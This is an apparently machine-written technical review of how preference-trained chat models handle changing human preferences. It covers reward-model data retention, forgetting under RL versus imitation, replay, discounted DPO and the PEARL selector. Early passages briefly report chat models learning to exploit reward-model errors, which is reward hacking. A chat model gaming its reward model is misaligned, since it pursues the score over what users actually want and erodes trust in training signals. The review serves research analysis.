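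| Policy | Comparisons in round four | Source | Judge's scores for the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Round four | Much better than after one round |
| Equal sample | 1,000 | About 250 from each round | Slightly better than latest only |
| Everything | 4,000 | 1,000 from each round | Best |

Wolf and colleagues plot the judge's scores against the chat model's KL divergence from its starting point. This measure, given in nats, is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The advantage of keeping all the feedback was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. After only one round of feedback, the judge's scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero, because the chat model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With four rounds, scores stayed positive at those distances under all three policies.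 Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

The policy of keeping everything had four times as much data as each of the others, so its success could come from the amount of data rather than the age of the data. The other two policies used the same number of comparisons, and replacing three-quarters of the latest ones with older ones made almost no difference. When the judge's standard was fixed, then, an old comparison was about as useful as a new one, and dropping old rounds hurt mainly because it left less data.

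The equal sample's small advantage is uncertain, because Wolf and colleagues completed only four random seeds for the latest-only policy, compared with eight for most experiments. They also restarted the chat model from the same point in every round, so it began each round writing much the same answers as in round one, and the old comparisons were still relevant to those answers. Recent comparisons might have had more of an advantage if training had continued from the latest chat model.

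When training continued from the latest chat model with the equal-sample policy, the model learned to exploit one reward model, and later rounds did not correct this. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, so better feedback later on doesn't necessarily undo the effects of a bad reward model.

A developer who can't keep old comparisons might keep the old reward models and average their scores. With the smallest reward models, this worked no better than using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, it worked almost as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round. All these models are very small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the pattern holds for large ones. Human judgments are also less consistent than a fixed model's scores, which probably makes extra comparisons more valuable.

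### How much a chat model forgets

Even with a perfect reward model, a chat model can lose abilities while learning new ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning prevents this.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on one task at a time: following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the models' performance on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. Some models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating given answers, here from a larger model. Others learned by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces the better ones.

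For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, imitation training lowered scores on the other tasks by 27.8 to 38.5 points. GRPO lowered them by 3.4 points after training on instructions and did not lower them after training on either of the other two tasks. In a separate test of ordinary conversation, the original model's answers beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This rate fell to zero after imitation training on arithmetic puzzles and was 42.0% after GRPO.

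Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to whose answers the model learns from. Learning to imitate another model's answers can require large changes to the model, because it may have been very unlikely to write those answers itself. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. In support of this, they found that imitation caused little forgetting if the model learned from its own correct answers and wrote new ones for each pass through the data. Using only answers written before training began was not enough to keep forgetting low.

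This explanation doesn't fit Llama 2 well. Its V3 learned from fresh answers by the version just before it, much like the models that forgot little here, yet it apparently got worse at rhyming.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found much more forgetting. They took models that read both images and text and trained them on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, finding a path through a grid, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across the five tasks, measured right after it learned each one and again at the end of training. GSPO is a later method related to GRPO.

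| Training method | Right after learning | At the end | Average loss on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 points |

The last column leaves out the fifth task, which the model had no chance to forget. The largest drop in accuracy under GSPO was in path-finding, from 85.9% to 43.2%. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't entirely fair, because those models had to answer directly while the others could reason step by step. This difference doesn't affect the drops within each method.

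Both papers found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with imitation, but they differ on how much forgetting remains. Much of that difference could come from what they tested. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained on one task and checked abilities the model already had, while Luo and colleagues trained on up to four more tasks and checked skills the model had only just learned. Before training, the model in the second study solved about 21% of the path-finding problems, so most of its skill at them was new and may have been easier to lose.

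That can't be the whole explanation, because older abilities declined too. Across other image tests, the average score fell from 59.5% before training to 53.1% after GRPO and 50.9% after GSPO. Longer sequences and less familiar tasks may require bigger changes to the model. In a simple simulation, Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning starts to cause forgetting when the new behavior is far enough from the old.

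Neither paper used human preferences as the reward, so neither shows how quickly a chat model would forget a learned preference, such as avoiding invented facts. The safety tests in *Retaining by Doing* are the closest evidence.

### Preventing forgetting with a little old material

Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no old data. After each task, it marks the parameters that changed most and penalizes later changes to them. With this method, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3% by the end of the task sequence. The drawback for preferences is that the method would protect outdated ones as strongly as lasting ones.

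Replay lets a developer choose what to protect, and it may need little data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested it on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned a series of language tasks. Without replay, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. Mixing in the model's own answers to old prompts reduced the loss to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.7 points with 10%. The 2.3-point loss was 46% smaller than with a tuned version of ordinary replay, which implies that ordinary replay lost about 4.2 points. Replaying low-scoring answers worked less well than ordinary replay, so Meta was probably right to bring back only the best answers.

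*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying self-generated data eliminated forgetting in a tiny model that learned four number tasks one after another. It also finds that forgetting depends on the model's capacity and learning rate, so no single proportion of replayed data will suit every model. Developers already use the technique on much larger models. For example, *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super further on a mix of its original training data and its own answers.

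### The price of dropping a round

The earlier window formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by dropping older comparisons. Suppose that each of four rounds brings 1,000 comparisons, and a developer wants to know what share of people prefer the shorter answer. If opinion hasn't changed, using only the latest round instead of all four doubles the typical error, from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. If opinion is moving, including the older rounds makes the estimate lag behind current opinion, and at some speed of change the two choices are equally accurate.

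The last column of the table shows that speed. The second and third rows apply the same calculation to kinds of prompts that make up only part of the data. Multilingual prompts, for example, were about 5% of the comparisons behind Llama 3.

| Share of the data | Comparisons per round | Error, latest round only | Error, all four rounds, no drift | Drift per round at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
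| 100% | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 5% | 50 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 1% | 10 | 15.8 points | 7.9 points | 9.1 points |

If preferences move by two points a round, the developer should drop the older rounds if every comparison helps to answer a given question, but keep them if only 5% do. The difference would be smaller for a real reward model, which can apply what it learns from one kind of prompt to another. But a cutoff that suits the most common requests will probably discard too much data on rare ones.

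Keeping all the old comparisons makes the reward model more expensive to train. A developer who needs to save money could drop some of the old comparisons on common subjects, where new ones are plentiful, and keep all those on rare subjects.

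## Non-stationary DPO: giving older comparisons less weight

Discounting gives an old comparison less weight instead of dropping it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adds discounting to direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a model directly on comparisons. In simulations where the judging standard changed sharply, this non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) predicted the latest judgments up to 20 percentage points better than ordinary DPO. Discounting can do the most harm when an old judgment is still right and no newer judgment repeats it, but the simulations didn't include such judgments.

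### How DPO works

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert calls it a breakthrough that made preference training more accessible when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF.

Ordinary RLHF looks for a chat model π that earns a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before preference training. It maximizes

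average reward − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where KL is the divergence that Wolf and colleagues measured and τ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/τ), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. If π is the best model for some reward, that reward must be

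r(x, a) = τ log [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] + τ log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, a is the answer and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Both answers to a prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels out of a comparison. The lead of a chosen answer A over a rejected answer B is then

h = τ log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − τ log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)],

and DPO minimizes −log sigmoid(h), the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With τ = 0.1, as in Son and colleagues' language-model experiments, a lead of one point means that training has made A about 22,000 times likelier relative to B. That is less drastic than it sounds, because raising the probability of every word in a 200-word answer by about 5% is enough.

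### Adding dates to the loss

Ordinary DPO assumes that one reward explains every comparison, whatever its date. Son and colleagues replace this assumption with the Dynamic Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have also applied to sports tournaments:

P(A beats B at time t) = sigmoid(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t)).

They don't try to estimate the reward at every date. They want only the reward at the present step T, and they use older comparisons as weaker evidence about it. The NS-DPO loss is

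L = − Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log sigmoid(h).

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and t is the step at which someone made the judgment. A step could be a day, a week or a batch. The term log sigmoid(h) is the same as in ordinary DPO. The new factor gives full weight to comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, and multiplies the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step further back. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. Training takes no more compute than ordinary DPO, but every comparison needs a date.

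NS-DPO fits every comparison to the present standard, whereas Koren's model of Netflix ratings allowed for change over time. If the standard has reversed, an old comparison is misleading at any weight, and the discount only reduces its effect.

During training, each comparison pushes the model toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with a strength proportional to γ^(T − t − 1) · sigmoid(−h). The second factor is near 1 when the model ranks the two answers badly wrong and near 0 once it has learned the right ranking. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 50 steps older than the newest has a strength of 0.073 if the model gets it wrong by three points (h = −3), while the newest has a strength of only 0.047 if the model already gets it right by three points (h = 3). Old comparisons can therefore still affect what the model learns, as long as newer ones don't contradict them.

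*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) also adds decay over time to preference optimization, but applies it within a conversation, where a user's needs can change from one message to the next. The paper doesn't address the aging of a dataset.

### A hundred steps at γ = 0.95

Son and colleagues used γ = 0.95 and 100 time steps in several experiments. A comparison's weight then halves every 13.5 steps.

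| Step at which someone made the judgment | Weight |
|---|---|
| 100 (newest) | 1 |
| 90 | 0.60 |
| 75 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.077 |
| 25 | 0.021 |
| 1 (oldest) | 0.006 |

If every step brings the same number of comparisons, their total weight equals that of about 20 steps at full weight. The newest quarter of the data has 73% of the weight and the older half has 7%. Precision falls less than total weight does, because many lightly weighted comparisons still help to average out noise. By Prati and de Faria's formula, the data are as precise as 39 steps at full weight.

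The discount reduces a subject's weight much more if the subject came up only in an early step. Suppose each step adds 100 comparisons, and 50 of those in the first step are about which household cleaners are safe to mix. In all 50, the annotator chose the answer that warned about toxic gas, and no later step covers the subject. These judgments have 0.5% of the total weight under ordinary DPO but only 0.016% under NS-DPO, where all 50 together count for less than a third of one new comparison.

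If someone then makes a single careless judgment the other way, it outweighs all the old ones combined. A model that learned about this subject only from these 51 comparisons would give the warning a 24% chance of winning, compared with 98% if all the comparisons had equal weight.

The model may barely learn the old judgments even if nobody contradicts them. With unlimited training and no penalty on large leads, it would learn the right ranking at any positive weight. Real training stops sooner, which has an effect similar to a penalty. For example, with a penalty of h²/2 on a lead of h, the 50 judgments give the warning a 94% chance of winning at full weight but only 54% after the discount.

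The starting model might still preserve the warning. In the language-model experiments, every method began with a model trained to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset, and Son and colleagues applied no discount at that stage. That training could also preserve outdated answers.

### The theoretical guarantee

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler class of model, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of d features. The true weights θ can change at every step, but the total distance they travel has a limit B_T:

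‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T.

The weights may move this distance in one jump or many small steps, so Son and colleagues don't need to know what form the drift takes. But they assume in their proof that B_T is known. In practice, a developer would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking people to judge saved pairs again.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much less reward the trained model earns by today's standard than the best possible model. They recommend

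γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT)),

and show that with n comparisons, regret is then very likely to be at most of order

d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The proof splits the error into learning error and tracking error, which correspond to chance error and lag in the earlier window formula.

With the recommended γ, the data's total weight equals that of about 1/(1 − γ) = √(dT/B_T) steps at full weight. Four times as much drift, B_T, therefore halves this effective memory. The memory should be longer when there are more features, d, much as a more flexible classifier needed a longer window in Mazzetto and Upfal's analysis. In Son and colleagues' smallest experiment, d is 8, T is 101 and B_T, the distance the feature weights travel, is about 3.1, which gives γ ≈ 0.94.

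Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, versus four times as many for methods that assume a fixed standard. The bound also assumes that the record gets longer as n grows, so it shrinks only if total drift, B_T, grows more slowly than the square root of n. If standards keep moving at a constant rate, B_T grows in proportion to n and the bound rises. The actual error need not rise, but the theorem no longer guarantees that a longer record will reduce it.

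The guarantee also makes two assumptions that matter for the household cleaners: every step contains some data, and the mix of prompts is the same at every step. A subject that appears only in the first step breaks the second assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

### An artificial drift with eight weights

The first experiment used artificial choices among 16 possible answers, with 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. The true weights stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated to new values over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. Son and colleagues tested each method on comparisons from step 101.

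Ordinary DPO did worst. NS-DPO got more than 80% of the test pairs right for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. A sliding window of 33 steps, roughly the period since the weights had settled, eventually did about as well. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse. A 10-step window reached a similar accuracy to the 33-step one but needed more training.

Son and colleagues conclude that discounting is less sensitive to its setting than a window is. That is true here, but giving up data does little harm on this task. At γ = 0.5, the discounted comparisons are as precise as three fresh steps, or 60 comparisons, which is apparently enough to estimate eight weights, and a language model has far more to learn. The sliding window appears only in this experiment, so the comparison between the two methods is untested on language models.

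### Opinions that move from one country to another

In the remaining experiments, Son and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. One experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains questions on world affairs and the share of people in each country who chose each option. They turned these shares into comparisons. If 40% of a country's respondents chose one option and 10% chose another, the first wins the comparison with a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

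For the first 33 steps, the labels followed American opinion. They then moved gradually to the opinion of Germany, Japan or Brazil and stayed there. Son and colleagues kept only options on which the two countries' shares differed by at least 0.2, and tested the models on new questions with the second country's answers.

NS-DPO got more than 60% of the test pairs right for each country. Ordinary DPO and IPO, a variant with a different loss, each got about 55%. NS-DPO's largest lead over ordinary DPO was close to 10 points. Son and colleagues also tried writing the time step into the prompt, which would in principle let the model learn a separate standard for each period, but this helped little.

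The test simulates a change in opinion over 100 steps by treating real American opinions as the earlier views and real German opinions as the later ones. A single public might change its mind on far fewer questions than the two countries disagree on.

### Labels that switch from one judge to another

Another experiment used prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model PairRM labelled the early comparisons and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81. Son and colleagues also varied the share of pairs that the two models labelled differently, from 50% to 100%. They trained on 10,000 comparisons and tested on 500 labelled by ArmoRM.

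The weights explain much of the expected result. The table shows how many labels are right by ArmoRM's standard when the judges disagree on 90% of pairs, first with all comparisons counted equally and then with comparisons weighted using γ = 0.95.

| Switch at step | ArmoRM's share of the data | ArmoRM's share of the weight | Right labels, equal weights | Right labels, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
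| 51 | 50% | 93% | 55% | 94% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% | 42% | 85% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% | 28% | 68% |

When the switch came at step 66 or 81, most of the labels ordinary DPO trained on were wrong by the final standard, so it learned the old standard. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in every case. Its advantage over ordinary DPO grew as the switch came later, but disappeared when the judges disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer.

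The third dataset used prompts from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data. The labels switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score, and the two scores disagreed on 70%, 80% or 90% of the pairs. NS-DPO again beat ordinary DPO and IPO, and its lead was larger when the switch was recent. The largest gaps in this test and the UltraFeedback one were about 20 points. When the change from helpfulness to safety was gradual, NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

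For the sudden switches, however, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change:

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − step of the change).

A change at step 51 gives 0.91 and one at step 81 gives 0.76. With either value, labels from just before the change get less than 1% of full weight. A developer may know the date of the change if it came from new annotation guidelines. If users' tastes changed on their own, nobody would know the date in advance, so a developer would probably get worse results than those reported.

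### What the simulations reward

Son and colleagues introduced all of this drift themselves. Their experiments show that discounting works when many old labels are wrong, but they give no evidence that real old labels are wrong that often.

The tests with sudden switches also leave out the most realistic range, because Son and colleagues tested no drift and disagreement on 50% or more of pairs, but nothing in between. Even if changed standards had caused all of Meta's first drop in accuracy, only about a third of verdicts would have flipped. If two standards disagree on a share ρ of pairs, an old label is right by the new standard with probability 1 − ρ. At 50% disagreement, old labels are on average no better than coin flips, and above 50% they are wrong more often than right.

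In that middle range, discounting trades precision for accuracy. If the standards disagree on 20% of pairs and the change comes at step 51, discounting at γ = 0.95 raises the share of correct labels from 90% to 99%, but it reduces precision from 100 steps' worth of data to 39. The gain in accuracy may be worth that loss for common requests but not for rare ones.

Another limitation is that every test uses only the latest labels, so retaining an earlier standard doesn't improve a method's score. The results therefore can't show whether a method has brought a model up to date or erased a value that people still hold. This seems harmless in the helpfulness-to-safety test because safety comes last. If the labels had switched from safety to helpfulness, however, a model would have scored better by learning to prefer the more helpful answer over the safer one.

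All the tests measure how well the trained model ranks existing pairs of answers. Son and colleagues don't report whether people would prefer the answers the model writes.

The general summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* points out that a good answer in 2025 to how capable language models are at mathematics is very different from a good answer in 2020. The method suits this example well, because an old judgment about that answer deserves little weight. But the method would discount a 2020 judgment about the clearest way to explain long division by exactly as much, because the discount depends only on age.

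### The test without drift

Son and colleagues argue that discounting is safe even when a developer doesn't know whether standards have changed. They tested NS-DPO on a version of UltraFeedback labelled throughout by ArmoRM, so the standard never changed, and it matched ordinary DPO. This result is useful because Koren found that discounting made film predictions worse. With 10,000 comparisons, the model apparently had enough data that losing some precision made little difference.

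This control probably doesn't test what happens when recent comparisons leave out subjects that older ones covered. Son and colleagues assigned each comparison to a time step at random, so the newest steps were a small random sample of the whole dataset. Any subject common enough to matter in the test probably appeared in them too. Real data don't arrive in random order. A developer may collect thousands of safety judgments before launch, then move on to coding and collect no more of them for months.

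A better control would keep the labels fixed but put all the comparisons about one subject, such as medicine, in the first 20 steps. With γ = 0.95, that fifth of the data would have only 1.1% of the weight. If accuracy fell on medical questions but not overall, discounting would have done harm that can't be seen in the average. *AIF-Gen*, a platform for generating artificial preference datasets, could be used to build this test, because it lets researchers change the prompts over time without changing the preferences.

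Developers could also measure a judgment's age by counting only newer comparisons on the same subject, instead of all the steps since the judgment was made. The 50 judgments about household cleaners would then keep their full weight until someone collected more. This requires sorting comparisons by subject, and it would also keep outdated judgments at full weight if no one collected newer ones on that subject. Avoiding that requires evidence about which preferences have changed, so that a model can forget only those, as *PEARL* proposes.

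## PEARL: forgetting only the preferences that have changed

Someone who used to want detailed answers may start to want short ones but still want them written formally. A system that forgets everything at the same rate then has to relearn the preference for formality, which it had already learned. *PEARL*, by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy of Amazon Web Services, uses much the same example to explain partial drift. Their method is designed to forget only the preferences that have changed, and in simulations it beat several methods that forget uniformly. However, the simulations reversed all of a user's preferences at once, so they didn't test partial drift.

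### Confidence that can go down again

PEARL trains a small neural network, the selector, rather than a language model. Several language models answer the user's prompt, and the selector picks one answer to show. The user rates only that answer. This is a bandit problem, in which a system learns only about the options it tries. A greedy selector always shows the answer with the highest predicted rating. Other selectors sometimes explore, which means showing an answer because its predicted rating is uncertain.

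Every rating increases a standard bandit method's confidence in its predictions. If a user's taste changes, the method stays confident in predictions that are now wrong and rarely tries alternatives. PEARL lets confidence fall again, using the following steps for each prompt.

1. The selector combines a user's profile with each answer to get a list of 128 features, g. From these it predicts a rating μ between 0 and 1.
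2. It calculates its uncertainty about each answer, σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g). The matrix A = λI + Σggᵀ adds up the features of all the answers rated so far, so σ is small for answers like those the selector has often seen rated. The term λI sets the uncertainty before any ratings.
3. It shows the answer with the highest μ + γεσ. Here ε is a running average of the selector's recent errors for this user, and γ, set to 4, controls how much it explores.
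4. The user gives a rating r. The selector adds ggᵀ to A, which lowers its uncertainty about similar answers.
5. If the error |r − μ| is larger than ε, and ε is above 0.05, the selector raises its uncertainty again along the features of that answer:

A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η(r − μ)²ggᵀ.

6. It updates the running error: ε ← 0.3ε + 0.7|r − μ|.

The constant η is 0.01, and a cap keeps uncertainty from rising above its starting level. The matrix records how much the selector has learned about each kind of answer, but not what it learned. Predictions change only when the network retrains, after every 1,000 interactions.

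### A user who stops wanting detail

Suppose there are only two features, detail and formality, and the selector has received 99 ratings for each. With λ = 1, both diagonal entries of A⁻¹ are 1/100, or 0.01. The selector shows a detailed answer with g = (1, 0) and predicts a rating of 0.9, but the user gives it 0.2. The running error was 0.1, so an error of 0.7 counts as a surprise.

Step 4 lowers the entry for detail to 1/101, or 0.0099. Step 5 then adds 0.01 × 0.7², or 0.0049. The table compares this with uniform forgetting strong enough to restore the same uncertainty about detail.

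| | Detail: entry in A⁻¹ | Detail: equivalent number of ratings | Formality: entry in A⁻¹ | Formality: equivalent number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rating | 0.0100 | 99 | 0.0100 | 99 |
| After step 4 | 0.0099 | 100 | 0.0100 | 99 |
| After step 5 (PEARL) | 0.0148 | 67 | 0.0100 | 99 |
| Uniform forgetting instead | 0.0148 | 67 | 0.0149 | 66 |

After one bad rating, PEARL reduces the selector's confidence about detail by a third and leaves its confidence about formality unchanged, whereas uniform forgetting reduces both by a third. This unnecessary loss of confidence grows with the number of features. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy show that if s of d directions have changed and the selector is about equally confident in all of them, uniform forgetting has to add d/s times as much uncertainty in total as forgetting only the changed directions. With 5 of 128 directions changed,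 that is about 26 times as much.

The running error, however, rises from 0.1 to 0.52 and multiplies the uncertainty about every answer shown to this user. The exploration bonus, γεσ, rises from 0.04 to 0.25 for an answer that differs only in detail, but it also rises from 0.04 to 0.21 for one that differs only in formality. So after a single surprise, most of the extra exploration doesn't depend on which preference changed.

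### Reversed ratings on PRISM

The main tests use the PRISM dataset (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), which covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, participants filled in a survey about what they wanted from AI, then talked with 21 language models on subjects of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. PRISM suits these tests because it has several rated answers to the same prompt and records who rated them.

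Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept the 5,011 interactions that had four answers and a clear gap between the best and worst. They first trained the selector on part of each user's ratings. Then they reversed all the ratings from a random share of users, so that these users' favorite answers became their worst. The table shows the average rating of the chosen answers after ten passes through the data, on a scale from 0 to 1, where one point is 0.01.

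| Users reversed | PEARL | PEARL without step 5 | Greedy | Never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | not reported | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

With preferences reversed for half the users, PEARL beat greedy choice by 4.0 points and the next-best neural bandit, PEARL without step 5, by 2.5. Without any reversals, it did about as well as greedy choice. The largest single gain came from updating at all, which raised the score from 0.541 to 0.601 even with greedy choice.

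When three-quarters of users had their ratings reversed, the selector that never updated did 5.7 points worse than random choice. This follows almost directly from the design. Without reversals, the selector beats random choice by 11 points, so it should trail by about 11 points for users whose ratings are reversed. Averaged across all users, that puts it 5.5 points below random. The result shows how harmful an outdated model is when most people want the opposite of what they used to want, which is an extreme assumption.

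The ten passes also favor exploration, because a selector that tries an answer on one pass can use its rating on the next. But real users don't keep returning to the same four answers. After a single pass, greedy choice was 1.3 points ahead of PEARL with 25% of users reversed, and there was no significant difference with 50%. PEARL was clearly ahead only with 75%, by 4.7 points.

In another test, the ratings of 75% of users changed gradually over three passes and then stayed the same. PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of greedy choice but only 0.2 ahead of the version without step 5, so selective forgetting added almost nothing when change was gradual.

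### Selective and uniform forgetting compared

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested several uniform methods with half the users reversed.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Reset all confidence when errors are high | 0.621 |
| No forgetting (PEARL without step 5) | 0.616 |
| Discount confidence by 0.1% per interaction | 0.614 |
| Discount confidence by 1% per interaction | 0.581 |
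| Sliding window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Sliding window of 200 interactions | 0.544 |

PEARL beat discounting and sliding windows by 3 to 10 points. Most of the uniform methods did worse than not forgetting, much as Koren found with film ratings. The windows may also have been at a disadvantage because they are listed among the baselines as not personalized. Without its information about users, PEARL scored 0.612, which would reduce its lead over the best window from 8 points to 5.

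The experiment doesn't show whether a reward model should keep, discount or drop its old comparisons. The discounting applies to the selector's confidence, not to the weight of old ratings in training, and PEARL's own network retrains only on a sliding window of the newest 2,000 ratings.

### Users whose preferences stayed the same

The figures for users whose ratings were never reversed matter most for judging whether stable values survive. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report regret, which here means the gap between the rating of the chosen answer and the rating of the best available answer. The table converts regret to points for the test in which half the users had their ratings reversed.

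| | Reversed users | Unchanged users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.5 | 19.0 | 27.3 |
| PEARL | 22.7 | 24.0 | 23.4 |

In the table, PEARL did 12.8 points better for reversed users but 5 points worse for unchanged ones. That is an average gain of 3.9 points, close to the main result of 4.0. Elsewhere, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy write that reversed users gained 5 points and unchanged users did about equally well under both methods, which would average only 2.5. So PEARL probably helped the people who had changed partly at the expense of those who hadn't. One possible reason is that everyone shares the same network and matrix, so one person's surprising ratings can affect the choices made for people with similar profiles.

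The test also does not show whether one person's stable preferences survive a change in the others, because a reversed user has no stable preferences left. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy find that after a reversal, errors were larger for people who had said they cared a lot about helpfulness, fluency or factual accuracy, but not for those who cared about creativity. They treat this as a sign that drift is partial. But the correlations are weak (0.18 at most), and because they reversed every rating, the pattern can only show which preferences the selector had learned well, not which ones had changed.

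A fairer test would reverse the effect of one quality, such as length, and leave the rest alone. PRISM isn't ideal for testing length, because Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

### Preferences that share features

Step 5 raises uncertainty along the features of the surprising answer, which may not match the preference that changed. The answer in the earlier example differed only in detail. If it had been both detailed and formal, with g = (0.8, 0.6), the same error would have added 0.0031 to the entry for detail and 0.0018 to the entry for formality. One low rating isn't enough to determine which of the two the user disliked.

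More ratings can settle this if the answers vary enough. If the user also gives a low rating to a detailed but casual answer and a high one to a short formal answer, detail is the more likely cause. But if the formal answers are nearly always the detailed ones, the two preferences remain hard to separate.

PRISM's survey suggests that some preferences go together. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that people's ratings of the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness formed one cluster, while their ratings of values, creativity and diversity formed another. A network that learns from people with related preferences may use the same features for several of them. A change in someone's taste in fluent writing could then reduce the selector's confidence that the person still cares about facts.

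Preferences may also change together, and then it would be right to forget several at once. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Each person named six everyday preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them on a seven-point scale before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of events, between two and five of the six ratings had shifted by at least three points. Some of those shifts could come from inconsistent rating, and the preferences were about things such as food and work habits, not AI answers.

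### Preferences that seldom come up

The advantage of selective forgetting is clearest for subjects that rarely get new ratings. If a system discounts its confidence by 1% per interaction, the entry in A⁻¹ for a subject that doesn't come up grows about 150-fold in 500 interactions. Control engineers have long called this problem estimator windup. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) explains that exponential forgetting works well only if new data keep covering every direction, and describes directional forgetting as one response. PEARL adapts that idea to neural networks. In Step 5, it leaves confidence about a subject unchanged until a surprising rating involves that subject's features.

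That protects confidence but not necessarily the preference. The network retrains on its newest 2,000 ratings, without the data it learned from before deployment. If none of those ratings concern household cleaners, the network could forget that people wanted a warning about toxic gas. Replay could fix that, but PEARL doesn't include it. Conversely, if someone's view on a rare subject has changed, the selector will stay confident in the old view until a rating contradicts it.

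Exploration also has a drawback that does not appear in average ratings. To check whether a user still wants the warning, the selector has to show an answer without it. A developer might reasonably remove answers without the warning from the selector's options instead of letting it learn from the user's reaction.

### Noise that looks like change

PEARL treats an error as surprising if it exceeds the user's running average, which is a low bar. If errors were purely random and normally distributed, between 42% and 50% of them would count as surprising. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report that step 5 takes effect in about 40% of interactions, so many of those surprises may be noise. Applying step 5 after every rating lowered the score only from 0.641 to 0.637, which suggests that the test for surprise contributes little.

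The simulation was also easier than real life because the user always gave a repeated answer the same rating. Real people are less consistent. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), participants both rated and ranked four models after talking with them, and the two methods agreed on the favorite only 68.8% of the time. A user who starts rating more harshly without changing preferences would also cause false alarms, since the selector learns from absolute ratings.

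Waiting for several surprises in the same direction would filter out some of this noise, but it would also delay the response to real changes. PRISM has only about three usable interactions per user, too few to tell a lasting change in preferences from a temporary one.

### The same people 22 months later

Real change among PRISM's participants looks much smaller than the simulated reversals. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues brought back 530 of them in September 2025. By then 32% used AI every day, up from 5% in 2023. When shown their earlier description of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed it still represented their preferences. Nearly half edited it, usually lightly. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

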